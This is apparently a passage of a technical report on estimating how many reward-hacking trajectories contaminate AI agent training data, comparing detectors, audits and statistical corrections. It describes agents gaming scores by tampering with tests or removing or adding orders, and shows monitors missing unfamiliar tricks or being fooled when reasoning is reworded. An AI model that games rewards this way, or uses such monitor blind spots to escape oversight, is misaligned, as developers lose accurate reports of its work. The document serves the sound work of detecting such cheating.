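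An auditor can generate as many contaminated trajectories as they want with models trained to misbehave. Two of the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained came to cheat in most of their attempts. They learned to cheat through the kind of training that would produce cheating in practice, but they always did it by tampering with the same test. Cheating by a model that cheats this often may also look different from cheating by a model that rarely does. Prompting a model to cheat is a poorer way to get these trajectories. Kezendirane cites work by Li and colleagues in which monitors trained on prompted cheating often failed to recognise cheating that arose during reinforcement learning.

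None of these collections includes kinds of cheating that nobody has thought of, noticed or trained into a model. Kezendirane imitated this situation with a third trick, which no prompt described. The agent adds orders that the task doesn't require and completes them, which raises the share of orders marked complete. Gemini flagged none of 5 scripted examples, and then none of 25 more. It usually described the extra work correctly but didn't call it manipulation, even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress.

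Gemini caught all 10 examples of the known tricks, so an auditor who tested only those would have put its sensitivity at 74% or more, with 95% confidence. It missed all 30 examples of the unnamed trick, which puts its sensitivity to that trick below 10%. All 30 examples came from one script, so this bound applies only to that version of the trick.

The small Llama monitor flagged the unnamed trick every time it had the full log. However, all of its explanations in the second test described the agent as removing required orders, when the agent had added extra ones. A high catch rate based on a misreading could easily disappear when the details of the task change.

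A measured sensitivity is therefore an average over the kinds of cheating in the calibration set:

Se = w₁ × Se₁ + w₂ × Se₂ + …

where each w is one kind's share of the examples. An auditor who reports the sensitivities separately lets readers apply other weights, including some weight on an unknown kind with a sensitivity of zero. If half the contamination in the running example were of a kind the detector never catches, its sensitivity would be 0.4 and the corrected rate would double to 0.25%.

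### How detectors perform in tests

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* presents TRACE, a benchmark of 517 coding trajectories, 249 of them benign. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories to match a list of 54 kinds of hack, and three software engineers reviewed them. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a "Detection Rate" of 45% when it judged trajectories one at a time and 63% when it compared several in a batch.

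The 63% is a macro F1 score by the paper's own definition of Detection Rate, although the paper describes it as the share of hacks detected. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and the macro version averages the F1 for hacks with the F1 for benign trajectories. On a set with this mix, flagging trajectories by tossing a coin would score about 50%. The correction formula requires sensitivity and the false positive rate separately, and neither can be recovered from this score. The paper reports that the judges unanimously flagged 3.5% of benign trajectories, so each judge's false positive rate was at least that high. These trajectories were deliberately hard to recognise as benign, and ordinary ones would probably cause fewer false alarms.

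TRACE also found that all the models had a higher Match Rate as the benign share of a batch rose from 25% to 90%. Match Rate scores how well a model names the type of hack once it has detected one. If detection changes in the same way, a judge that reads batches has no fixed sensitivity or false positive rate, but the correction in the previous section assumes fixed values. In the running example, 99% of random batches of ten would contain no contaminated trajectory, so an auditor who uses batches should calibrate on batches with the same mix.

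Belenky and colleagues built a detector that needs much less compute. They trained a small network of 14 million parameters to turn each Terminal-Wrench trajectory into a list of 128 numbers, so that trajectories with similar outcomes get similar lists. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, then gives the probability of a hack. They tested it on 690 trajectories from tasks not in the training data. The probe caught 83% of hacks when the threshold was set to flag 5% of clean trajectories.

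GPT-5.4 as a judge caught 71% at the same false positive rate, but on an easier set of 442 trajectories. This set excluded trajectories in which the agent refused an instruction to cheat, because the judge tends to flag agents for discussing cheating. The probe caught 91% on this set, but it had the advantage of training on data from the same collection, while the judge had only a prompt.

Some detectors do worse than chance. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model that received the task, the trajectory and the outcome missed 65% of hacks and flagged 62.5% of legitimate runs. Evidence of a hack can lie outside the trajectory, for example in the grader's source code or in the record of how the grader scored the run.

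Applied to a dataset with a contamination rate of 0.1%, these error rates would give very low precision:

| Detector and test | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision at 0.1% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 690 trajectories (Belenky and colleagues) | 83% | 5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4, 442 trajectories (Belenky and colleagues) | 71% | 5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, cheating on the task (Harbor) | 99% | 1.3% | 7.3% |
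| Gemini, main test (Kezendirane) | 64% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Language model with the trajectory only (*BenchShield*) | 35% | 62.5% | 0.06% |

In a million trajectories, 1,000 of them contaminated, the probe would catch 830 and raise almost 50,000 false alarms. Catching all 1,000 would increase its precision to only 2%. For half its flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. The test set's 467 clean trajectories are too few to confirm a rate that low, because even a threshold that flagged none of them would give an upper bound of 0.64%.

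### Using old error rates on new data

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each judge in each environment, because judges use different parts of the 0–10 scoring scale. Each threshold gives a 5% false positive rate on validation data from that environment. A single threshold for all environments could be too strict in one and too loose in another, even if its false positive rate averaged 5%.

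A detector's sensitivity also depends on what the logs include and how they are worded. When Belenky and colleagues deleted the agents' written reasoning and kept only the commands and their output, the share of hacks that their probe caught fell from 83% to 9%. Training a new network on the stripped logs raised it to only 23%. They also took 30 hacks that the probe had caught and had a language model rewrite the reasoning in neutral technical language, and the probe then missed 7 of them. A developer whose logs omit the agents' reasoning, or whose agents describe their work in a different style, can't assume that the probe will catch 83% of hacks.

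The false positive rate of a medical test can vary widely between studies. *Building up to a hierarchical model* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) lists 13 studies that checked COVID-19 antibody tests on people known not to have had the disease. Across all 13, 16 of 3,324 people tested positive, or 0.48%. One study found no false positives in 1,102 people, and another found 4 in 150. If the rate were 0.48% everywhere, a study of 1,102 people would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding no false positives. An auditor who calibrated on the first study would have estimated a false positive rate far too low for the second.

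### Errors in the reference labels

All these measurements assume the reference labels are correct, but reviewers disagree. TRACE's reviewers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 on whether a trajectory contained a hack, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With equal numbers of hacks and benign trajectories, that would mean they agreed about 89% of the time. They rejected about 19% of the generated trajectories, more often in subjective categories such as adding needless complexity to satisfy a metric. The remaining trajectories are therefore easier to classify than the full generated set, whereas a real audit can't drop its borderline cases.

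Consistent labels can still be wrong. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* found that three language models agreed with one another on 91% of trajectories, though even the best one detected hacks poorly. Labels from language models, like those in BAITBENCH, can therefore share the errors of the detector under test.

When contamination is rare, a small rate of labelling errors can distort the measured sensitivity. Suppose reviewers label 100,000 random trajectories from the running example, of which 126 are contaminated. They miss 10% of the contaminated ones and wrongly call 0.1% of the clean ones contaminated. They therefore label 213 trajectories as contaminated, of which 100 are clean. If the detector's errors are unrelated to the reviewers', it flags about 91 of the 213, so its measured sensitivity is 43% instead of the true 80%. The measured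 false positive rate hardly changes, at 0.51%.

Using these figures in the correction gives a contamination rate of 0.213%, exactly the rate at which the reviewers labelled trajectories contaminated. The correction estimates what the reviewers would have reported if they had read every trajectory, so it includes any mistakes they would have made.

Measured sensitivity is instead too high if the reviewers and the detector wrongly flag the same clean trajectories. If the detector flagged all 100 of the mislabelled clean trajectories, its measured sensitivity would be 89%. Shared errors are likely when reviewers see the detector's output before labelling, so they should label without it. Having a second reviewer check all 213 "contaminated" labels would take little work and remove most of the false ones.

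Some tasks allow labels that don't depend on a reader's judgement. Kezendirane's procedure works as follows:

1. Replay the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment and check that the results match the log.
2. Look for a known trick, such as removing an unfinished order from the list.
3. Undo the effect of that trick on the final state and recompute the score.
4. If the score falls, label the episode a successful exploit.

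In one scenario, one agent got two quantities wrong and left out evidence for a third order, while another removed three unfinished orders. Both ended with the same score and the same real progress, and the only way to tell them apart was to undo the trick of removing the orders. The labels still don't show whether an agent took a shortcut deliberately or was confused, and the procedure requires an environment that developers can replay and a list of tricks to look for.

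### A prior on the error rates

An auditor who doesn't know the error rates exactly can give them probability distributions and carry the uncertainty through to the contamination rate. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) does this for a disputed survey. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19, and 50 tested positive (1.5%). After adjusting for the make-up of the sample, the researchers reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county had been infected, at least 50 times the official count. This implied that the disease was much less deadly than other estimates had suggested.

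The test gave 2 false positives on 401 people without antibodies, a rate of 0.5%. The 95% upper bound on that rate is nearly 1.6%, so false positives could explain every positive result in the survey.

The model of Gelman and Carpenter has three parts, written here for trajectories:

flags in the dataset ~ Binomial(n, Se × π + FPR × (1 − π))

false alarms in calibration ~ Binomial(m₀, FPR)

catches in calibration ~ Binomial(m₁, Se)

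The analysis used uniform priors between 0 and 1 for π, sensitivity and specificity. For Santa Clara, the 95% interval was 0 to 1.8%. A later version by Gelman and Vehtari gives 0.1% to 1.9%.

In the running example, calibration gave 10 false alarms on 2,000 clean trajectories and 80 catches among 100 contaminated ones. A simple simulation comes close to the exact answer:

1. Draw a false positive rate from Beta(11, 1,991) and a sensitivity from Beta(81, 21), the distributions that result from uniform priors and the calibration counts.
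2. Put both into the correction formula with q = 0.6%.
3. Discard the draw if the rate is negative, which happens about 35% of the time.
4. Repeat many times and take the remaining rates as the posterior.

The median rate is about 0.17%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.40% and a little over a one in four probability that the rate is below 0.1%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* found that the Santa Clara posterior has a second peak at zero, which approximations like the variance formula in the previous section can miss.

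This version assumes that the detector makes errors at the same rate in the calibration set and the dataset. Gelman and Carpenter relax that assumption with a hierarchical model, in which each study has its own sensitivity and specificity, drawn from a common distribution. They then have to estimate how widely the studies vary, which was harder for sensitivity, with only three studies, than for specificity, with 13. Under a weak prior on the variation, the upper end of the interval for the infection rate rose from 1.8% to 16%, because the model allowed for a sensitivity below 10% in the Santa Clara survey, at which the test would have missed most infections. Gelman and Carpenter thought such a low sensitivity unrealistic and chose a stronger prior, under which a new study's sensitivity would usually be between 78% and 87%. The interval was then 0.1% to 2.1%.

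The same step widens the interval for the running example. If the false positive rate on the new dataset typically differs from the calibrated rate by a factor of 1.35, the upper end rises from 0.40% to about 0.5%. With a factor of 2.7, it rises to almost 0.7%. Variation in the false positive rate can't raise it much above 0.75%, which is the estimate when every flag is correct and the sensitivity is 0.8, but uncertainty about sensitivity can raise it further, with no similar limit.

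### Bounds from assumed ranges

Other researchers prefer not to put probabilities on the error rates. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, call it misguided to report point estimates that rest on poorly justified assumptions. They start from weak assumptions that most people would accept and report every infection rate compatible with them. For a dataset that a detector has scanned in full, their approach uses the identity

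π = q × precision + (1 − q) × false omission rate

If an auditor assumes only that precision is between 10% and 30% and that the false omission rate is at most 0.05%, the contamination rate is between 0.06% and 0.23%.

Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, accepts the approach but objects to this choice of inputs. Manski and Molinari assumed that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative were infected. Under that assumption, even if every test is negative, the upper bound on the infection rate can't fall below 40%, and the lower bound among the people tested can't reach zero. The assumption also implied a test sensitivity of 22% to 53% in one of Stoye's examples, far below any plausible value. Stoye instead assumes a range for sensitivity, which doesn't fix the infection rate in advance and which other researchers can compare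 with published measurements.

His objection applies to trajectories too. Precision and the false omission rate both depend on the contamination rate, so assuming ranges for them partly assumes the result. In the example above, assuming a precision of at least 10% rules out any contamination rate below 0.06% before anyone has checked a flag.

Stoye's version amounts to putting the ends of each assumed range into the correction formula. For the running example this gives:

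| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false positive rate | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.45% to 0.55% | 0.06% to 0.22% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.4% to 0.6% | 0 to 0.29% |
| 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.24% to 0.92% | 0 to 0.51% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.6% | 0 to 0.86% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.6% | 0 to 6% |

The third row takes its ranges from the 95% intervals for the calibration counts, so it is the most comparable to the Bayesian interval of 0 to 0.40%. It is wider because it allows the lowest sensitivity and the lowest false positive rate to occur together, which is unlikely under the Bayesian model. The first two rows are narrower only because they assume tighter ranges than 2,000 clean trajectories can support.

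People who prefer bounds object that priors can decide the answer without appearing to. The Santa Clara case partly supports this. In the hierarchical model with weak priors, Gelman and Vehtari found that the estimated infection rate was about ten times as sensitive to changes in the prior as to changes in the weight of the data. Gelman and Carpenter reply that every reasonable analysis depends on outside information. The original survey team used no prior, but it assumed that specificity was the same in every study, which is a stronger assumption than any Gelman and Carpenter made. Assumed ranges also depend on outside information, since someone has to choose their endpoints. A range that starts at 0.70 treats a sensitivity of 0.70 as entirely possible and 0.69 as impossible, and it can't give the probability that the rate is below a target.

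This disagreement matters little for the false positive rate, because the auditor can settle most of it by running the detector on more clean trajectories. It matters much more for sensitivity to unknown kinds of cheating. No calibration set contains examples of them, so the posterior for that sensitivity is the same as the prior, and any bound on it comes from the assumed range. The range has the advantage of making this reliance on assumptions obvious. An outsider can see that the last row of the table reaches 6% because it allows a sensitivity of 0.1, and can ask the developer what evidence rules out a sensitivity that low.

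## Using detector scores to choose which trajectories to label

An auditor who can sample trajectories from the dataset itself doesn't need to know the detector's error rates. The auditor can use the detector only to choose which trajectories to label, then calculate the contamination rate from the labels.

### The two-part audit

The simplest version treats flagged and unflagged trajectories as two strata:

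1. Draw a random sample of the flagged trajectories and label them. The contaminated share estimates the precision.
2. Draw a random sample of the unflagged trajectories and label them. The contaminated share estimates the false omission rate.
3. Weight each share by the size of its part and add them:

π = q × precision + (1 − q) × false omission rate

Manski and Molinari used the same identity with assumed ranges, and here labels replace the assumptions.

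Suppose the auditor of the running example labels 300 of the 6,000 flagged trajectories and finds 50 contaminated. The precision is then about 16.7%, so about 1,000 of the flagged trajectories are contaminated, with a 95% interval from 760 to 1,280. The auditor also labels 3,000 of the 994,000 unflagged trajectories and finds none contaminated, so the estimate for the whole dataset is 0.1%. But by the rule of three, the unflagged part could still contain about 990 contaminated trajectories. To bound the total, the auditor splits the 5% error allowance evenly between the two parts. The upper bounds are then 1,280 flagged and 1,220 unflagged trajectories, for a total of 2,500, or 0.25% of the dataset.

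This calculation doesn't use the detector's sensitivity or false positive rate, and the audit data can be used to estimate both. About 5,000 false alarms among 999,000 clean trajectories give a false positive rate of 0.5%. If the detector caught at least 760 contaminated trajectories and missed at most 1,220, its sensitivity is at least 38%. This is a weak claim compared with the 80% measured on 100 collected examples, but it covers every kind of cheating in the dataset that a reviewer would recognise, including kinds nobody had thought to collect.

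The unflagged part now limits how low the upper bound can go. Labeling all 6,000 flagged trajectories would show exactly how many of them are contaminated, but the upper bound would still be 0.20%. A better detector wouldn't lower it much either. With a sensitivity of 99%, only 13 contaminated trajectories would remain unflagged, but 3,000 clean labels would still be consistent with as many as 990. The better detector only raises the chance, from 47% to 96%, that all 3,000 labels are clean. A later section works out how many unflagged trajectories must be labeled to reach a given target.

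An auditor who drew the same 3,300 labels uniformly from the whole dataset would find about four contaminated trajectories, with a standard error of 0.062 percentage points. The two-part audit's standard error is 0.031 points, which a uniform sample would need about 12,600 labels to match. A two-part audit of this size is much better at proving that contamination exists than at ruling it out. Compared with a uniform audit that finds four contaminated trajectories, it raises the lower bound from 0.03% to 0.08%, but it lowers the upper bound only from 0.28% to 0.25% when it finds no contamination among the unflagged trajectories.

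Swedish hate crime statistics, for example, are compiled without the second sample. Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025) explain in *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* that Swedish police file about 1.5 million reports a year, and that the reporting software asks officers whether they suspect a hate motive. In 2020 officers flagged 6,300 reports. Experts at the National Council for Crime Prevention read all of them and confirmed 54%, or about 3,400, as hate crimes. The experts do not annotate the unflagged reports, so nobody knows how many hate crimes the officers missed. Even if the experts read 3,000 unflagged reports and found no hate crimes, about 1,500 could remain.

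### What remains after deleting the flags

If a developer deletes every flagged trajectory, the false omission rate becomes the contamination rate of the training set. The audit's upper bound on this rate is 0.1%, four times the true figure in the running example. The 300 labels on flagged trajectories don't lower that bound, so a developer who only needs a claim about the filtered dataset should use nearly all the labels on the unflagged part. If all 3,300 labelled trajectories came from that part and none were contaminated, the bound would be 0.09%.

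Reviewing the flagged trajectories and keeping the clean ones, rather than deleting them all, hardly changes the contamination rate, because 5,000 trajectories are only 0.5% of the dataset. But it may affect what the model learns. Kezendirane's monitor raised far more false alarms on honest failures than on scripted honest work, so deleting every flagged trajectory could remove a large share of a dataset's honest failures.

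If a developer finds a contaminated trajectory in the unflagged sample, writes a rule that catches this kind of cheating, and deletes everything the rule matches, the developer can't then count the other 2,999 labels as a clean sample of what remains. This procedure would turn any sample into a clean one, whatever else the dataset contained. The new rule may well have improved the dataset, and the developer can label a fresh random sample to estimate by how much.

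### Sampling in proportion to a score

Most detectors produce a score, such as a probability of cheating, and a flag only records whether the score passed a threshold. An auditor can use the whole score by making high-scoring trajectories more likely to be drawn. If p_i is the chance that a single draw picks trajectory i, and y_i is 1 for a contaminated trajectory and 0 for a clean one, then after m draws with replacement

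estimated number contaminated = (1/m) × (sum of y_i / p_i over the draws)

This method is called inverse-probability weighting. A trajectory that is half as likely to be drawn counts twice as much if drawn, so the estimate is right on average whatever the scores are. The two-part audit works the same way with only two weights. The auditor labels one in 20 flagged trajectories and one in 331 unflagged ones, so each contaminated trajectory the auditor finds counts as 20 if it was flagged and 331 if it was not.

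Waldetoft and colleagues propose this for the police reports, using a text classifier's predicted probability as the score. They prove that the variance falls to zero as the classifier approaches perfection, because every draw would then be a hate crime and give the same estimate of the total. For counts of particular types, such as antisemitic crimes, they suggest stratifying by the predicted class. Their classifier was trained on over 100,000 expert-labelled reports, and few developers have that many labelled trajectories for cheating by agents.

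A detector that misses one kind of cheating has the opposite effect. Suppose the average score in the running example is 0.01, but trajectories with one kind of cheating score 0.0001. With 3,300 draws, each of these trajectories has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of entering the sample. If one does, it adds 30,000 trajectories to the estimate, or three percentage points. The estimator is still unbiased, so its average over an enormous number of audits would be about right, but the estimate from a single audit will almost always be too low and very occasionally far too high.

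Adding a constant to every score, called a floor, limits the damage. With a floor equal to the average score, half of the draws are in effect a uniform sample. No find can then count for more than about 606 trajectories, twice its weight in a fully uniform sample of the same size. In general, if a share f of the draws is spread evenly, the upper bound after no finds is

π ≤ 3 / (f × m)

For 3,300 draws and f = ½, the bound is 0.18%. Shifting labels toward high-scoring trajectories makes the estimate more precise when the detector is good, but it raises the upper bound on contamination that an audit can give when it finds no contaminated trajectories.

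### One find that counts for 331

The weight of 331 in the two-part audit is modest by comparison, but it still makes the result jumpy. Of the 1,258 contaminated trajectories in the running example, 252 are unflagged, so the 3,000 unflagged labels would turn up 0.76 of them on average. If the flagged part gives 1,000 each time, the possible results are:

| Contaminated among 3,000 unflagged | Chance | Estimated total | Upper bound on the rate |
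|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 1,000 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 36% | 1,331 | 0.31% |
| 2 | 14% | 1,663 | 0.37% |

A developer who repeats the audit every month could see the estimate rise by a third because of one trajectory, even if the data hasn't changed.

The textbook interval is too narrow when the unflagged sample contains no contaminated trajectories, because it then treats the false omission rate as known to be zero. The resulting 95% interval for the total runs from about 750 to 1,250 and just misses the true total of 1,258. In the running example, this kind of interval would miss the true total in about a quarter of audits, instead of the intended 5%. Adding separate exact bounds for the two parts, as above, avoids the problem.

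Labelling mistakes carry the same weight. If reviewers wrongly call 0.1% of clean trajectories contaminated, the unflagged sample will contain about three false finds, which add almost 1,000 trajectories to the estimate and nearly double it. A second reviewer should therefore check every find in the unflagged sample. Contaminated trajectories that the reviewers missed are harder to catch because they are among the roughly 3,000 labelled clean.

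### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest's estimates of rule-breaking content come from score-weighted audits, which it has run every day for over a year. Dobi and colleagues give each piece of content the sampling weight

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views, s is a risk score from the company's safety models and ε is the floor. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect the sample, and Pinterest sets both to 1. Content without a score gets an imputed one, such as the day's median, so that it can still be drawn. The system samples between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas, and a language model labels them. Compared with sampling by views alone, using the scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

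Raising γ makes sampling rely more heavily on the score, which helps only up to a point. In a simulation with 10,000 draws from 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items with extreme weights dominated each estimate. The team recommends the smallest γ that yields enough violations.

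The simulation also tested an outdated risk score. Severely degrading the score widened the interval by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3%. This supports the claim that a bad score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't shift it. However, the simulated violations almost never had scores near zero, so the test provides little evidence about a detector that gives some kind of cheating the same score as honest work.

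To monitor the weights, the team uses an approximation to the effective sample size that Leslie Kish introduced:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Each weight is the number of views (or trajectories) that a sampled item stands for. For the two-part audit, the formula gives 3,035, slightly fewer than the 3,300 labels, although the estimate is as precise as one from 12,600 uniformly sampled labels. The formula measures only how uneven the weights are, not where the contamination is. In the test with the degraded score, its result hardly changed while the interval widened, which is why Pinterest's dashboards also show the number of violations found.

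Much of this carries over to trajectories. Replacing views with a trajectory's length or another training weight gives an audit of π_w, the weighted rate, and setting C to 1 for every trajectory gives the plain rate. One sample can also provide separate estimates for each environment or stage of training, if the auditor records these for each sampled trajectory, though small groups will have few labels. Pinterest's floor, one millionth in the simulations, keeps every item eligible but barely limits the weights. An auditor with a few thousand labels needs a larger one, which sends a substantial share of the labels to low-scoring trajectories.

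If the labeller makes more mistakes on risky or popular content, error rates measured on a convenient test set will be wrong for the weighted estimate. Pinterest therefore sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and applies the same weights when it calculates the error rates. When the measured share jumps, it labels the sampled items again and has experts check the violations that most affect the estimate before treating the change as real. In two policy areas, a majority vote of three human reviewers had an F1 score about three points higher than a single reviewer's.

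Pinterest's scale and repetition do not carry over to auditing a training dataset. Pinterest can average seven daily estimates, so a single heavily weighted find soon loses its influence, whereas a developer usually audits a dataset once. Pinterest can also label tens of thousands of items because it uses a language model to label them. At a contamination rate near 0.1%, such a labeller would bring back the false positive problem that the two-part audit was meant to avoid.

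### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from machine learning, starts from the detector's average and corrects it with labelled cases:

rate = flagged fraction − average of (flag − label) over the labelled trajectories

Flags and labels are both 1 for contaminated and 0 for clean. Suppose an auditor labels 3,300 random trajectories from the running example. The detector flagged 20 of them, three of which are contaminated, and missed one other contaminated trajectory. The flags therefore overcount by 20 − 4 = 16 trajectories, or 0.485% of the sample. Subtracting this from the overall flag rate gives an estimate of 0.6% − 0.485% = 0.115%.

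Chen and colleagues compare prediction-powered inference with the Rogan–Gladen estimator when the labelled cases are a random subset of the data. They prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference has lower variance unless the detector is perfect, when the two are equal. In the running example, false alarms add almost the same noise to both, but the Rogan–Gladen estimator then divides by Se − FPR, which magnifies the noise.

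Being better than Rogan–Gladen isn't enough when contamination is rare. Putting the running example into their variance formulas gives:

| Use of 3,300 labels | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, random calibration sample | 0.158 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.126 |
| Labels alone, detector ignored | 0.062 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.057 |
| Two-part audit, 300 flagged and 3,000 unflagged | 0.031 |

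Here, plain prediction-powered inference gives an estimate twice as noisy as one from the labels alone. It is less noisy only when detector errors are rarer than contamination, but the detector misclassifies 0.525% of trajectories and 0.126% are contaminated.

The tuned version, known as PPI++, multiplies the detector's contribution by a factor λ chosen to minimise the variance. The best λ in the running example is about one sixth, close to the detector's precision, so that each flag counts roughly for what it is worth. For a rare property and a low false positive rate, the share of the variance that tuning removes compared with labels alone is approximately

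sensitivity × precision

The saving is 0.8 × 0.168, or 13%, which is equivalent to about 500 extra labels on top of the 3,300. If the false positive rate were 0.01% instead of 0.5%, precision would be 91% and the saving would be 73%. Prediction-powered inference can therefore help a great deal with rare contamination, but only if false positives are even rarer than the contamination.

For yes-or-no labels, the most efficient estimator that Chen and colleagues derive is the two-part formula, with precision and the false omission rate estimated from the random sample. The last two rows of the table therefore differ only in which trajectories the auditor labelled. A random sample of 3,300 contains about 20 flagged trajectories, while the two-part audit selects 300.

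Their experiments don't test contamination this rare. The simulations cover true rates from 10% to 90%, and in that range the efficient estimator and the tuned version gave intervals 35–55% narrower than plain prediction-powered inference. On the Chatbot Arena votes, those two methods' 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for the plain version. The figures for rare contamination come from the formulas alone, and with only about four contaminated trajectories in the sample, an interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate would be unreliable.

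The two approaches also rest on different assumptions. Rogan–Gladen can use a calibration set with any share of contaminated trajectories, as Lee and colleagues showed, but the detector's error rates must be the same there as in the dataset. Prediction-powered inference works whatever the error rates are, but in its basic form it needs labels on a random sample of the dataset. An auditor with access to the dataset can draw a random sample, but nobody can guarantee that the error rates are the same in the calibration set and the dataset.

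*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows that assuming a judge's error rates are constant can give badly wrong results for agents. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent trajectories with expert labels. In that analysis, three judges recognised 84–88% of successful attempts among the shortest third of trajectories but only 18–48% among the longest third. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues corrected each agent's success rate with a judge's average error rates, which they knew exactly. The corrected rates were off by as much as 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions.

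Random human audits kept the bias below 0.3 points. The estimator combines a predicted probability m for every trajectory with a weighted correction for the labelled ones:

rate = average over all trajectories of [ m + (R/φ) × (label − m) ]

Here φ is the known chance that a trajectory is labelled, and R is 1 if it was labelled and 0 if not. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as every φ is above zero, the labels are correct, and the auditor never uses a trajectory's own label to make its prediction.

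To choose φ, Ameur and colleagues run a pilot audit and then label trajectories in proportion to √(m(1 − m)), which is largest where the outcome is most uncertain, subject to a floor. In their simulations, the ideal allocation lowered the variance by only about 7% compared with uniform auditing, but they were estimating success rates, and successes are common. In the running example, where contamination is rare, the two-part audit lowers the variance by about 74%. With so little contamination, though, a pilot may find none among the unflagged trajectories. The estimated m there is then zero, so the rule assigns them no labels beyond the floor, and the choice of floor determines the upper bound.

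### Audits during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an audit can also change what the model learns, because the developer can lower the reward of a cheat before the model trains on it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record can't replace such audits. If the automatic grader accepts some wrong answers, the record of prompts, attempts and rewards looks the same as if every accepted answer were right. Detecting the errors therefore requires another source of information about correctness, such as a reviewer or a stricter test.

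A stricter test often takes too many resources to run on every attempt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied how to allocate a limited number of checks, using Countdown-Code and a set of LeetCode programming problems. They started with small models that already cheated in about a quarter of their attempts. In Countdown-Code, the researchers could check 28% of the attempts that passed the ordinary test.

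An obvious way to use inverse-probability weighting is to check a random sample of passing attempts and increase the penalty for each caught cheat to account for the cheats nobody checked. A passing attempt earns 1.2, and a full audit would reduce a cheat's reward to −0.8. If only 28% of passing attempts are checked, a caught cheat's reward has to fall to 1.2 − 2/0.28, or about −5.9, to have the same effect on average. This design brought cheating below 1% by the end of every run. Li and colleagues also tested an unbiased correction that reweights whole groups of attempts at the same puzzle, which left cheating at 0.35–2.19%.

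Both versions of the random unbiased correction damaged the model's ability to solve puzzles. They were compared with a deliberately biased method, which checks the groups with the fewest passing attempts first and gives caught cheats a fixed value of −0.8. On new puzzles, models trained with the first version were 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points less accurate than models trained with the biased method, and models trained with the second were 8.0 to 11.5 points less accurate.

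In a control experiment, Li and colleagues checked every passing attempt, and accuracy stayed within about two points of the biased method. The unbiased corrections give the same update on average as this full audit, so the average update can't explain the gap. In one run, they recovered most of the lost accuracy by giving more of the checks to groups with few passing attempts, while keeping the group correction unbiased. They attribute the damage to the randomness of the corrections and the way the checks were distributed, but haven't established which part of the randomness is responsible. The same group correction did no detectable harm on the LeetCode problems, though accuracy there barely changed even when cheating was widespread.

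A large weight does more damage in training than in an estimate. An auditor estimating a rate averages all the weighted finds, so their errors partly cancel. In training, each heavily weighted correction changes the model immediately, and the changed model produces the next attempts.

Weighting can also become biased in the many versions of GRPO that divide each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. A reward of −5.9 inflates that standard deviation, which caps the penalty. If a group of eight contains four cheats and only one is caught, the other three each get a positive signal of 0.59, compared with 0.17 for honest failures. When Li and colleagues combined this scaling with individually weighted checks, cheating settled at 19%.

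The biased method suppressed cheating most effectively with few checks, but its labels can't be reweighted to estimate the contamination rate. Once the checks run out, the remaining groups have no chance of being checked at that step, so no weighting can make the checked groups represent them. To estimate the rate, a developer who uses this method also has to set aside some checks for a random sample of all attempts.

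## Combining several detectors

A second detector can catch contaminated trajectories that the first one misses, and the number that both catch can help estimate how many both missed. Suppose a developer runs the running example's detector, A, alongside a detector B with a sensitivity of 0.7 and the same false positive rate of 0.5%. The developer can flag a trajectory when either detector fires, to catch more contamination, or only when both fire, to reduce false alarms.

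### Flagging on either or both

If the detectors make their errors independently, B misses 30% of the 20% that A misses. Only 6% of contaminated trajectories then escape both, so the either-rule has a sensitivity of 0.94. Its false positive rate is 1 − 0.995², or about 1%. For the both-rule, the rates multiply: 0.8 × 0.7 gives a sensitivity of 0.56, and 0.5% × 0.5% gives a false positive rate of 0.0025%. On the running example's million trajectories, this comes to:

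| Rule | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Contaminated caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.80 | 0.5% | 1,006 | 4,994 | 17% |
| Either | 0.94 | 1.0% | 1,183 | 9,962 | 11% |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.0025% | 704 | 25 | 97% |

Flagging a trajectory only when both detectors flag it loses about 300 true detections but removes nearly all the false alarms. The correction formula would then work well even at this contamination rate.

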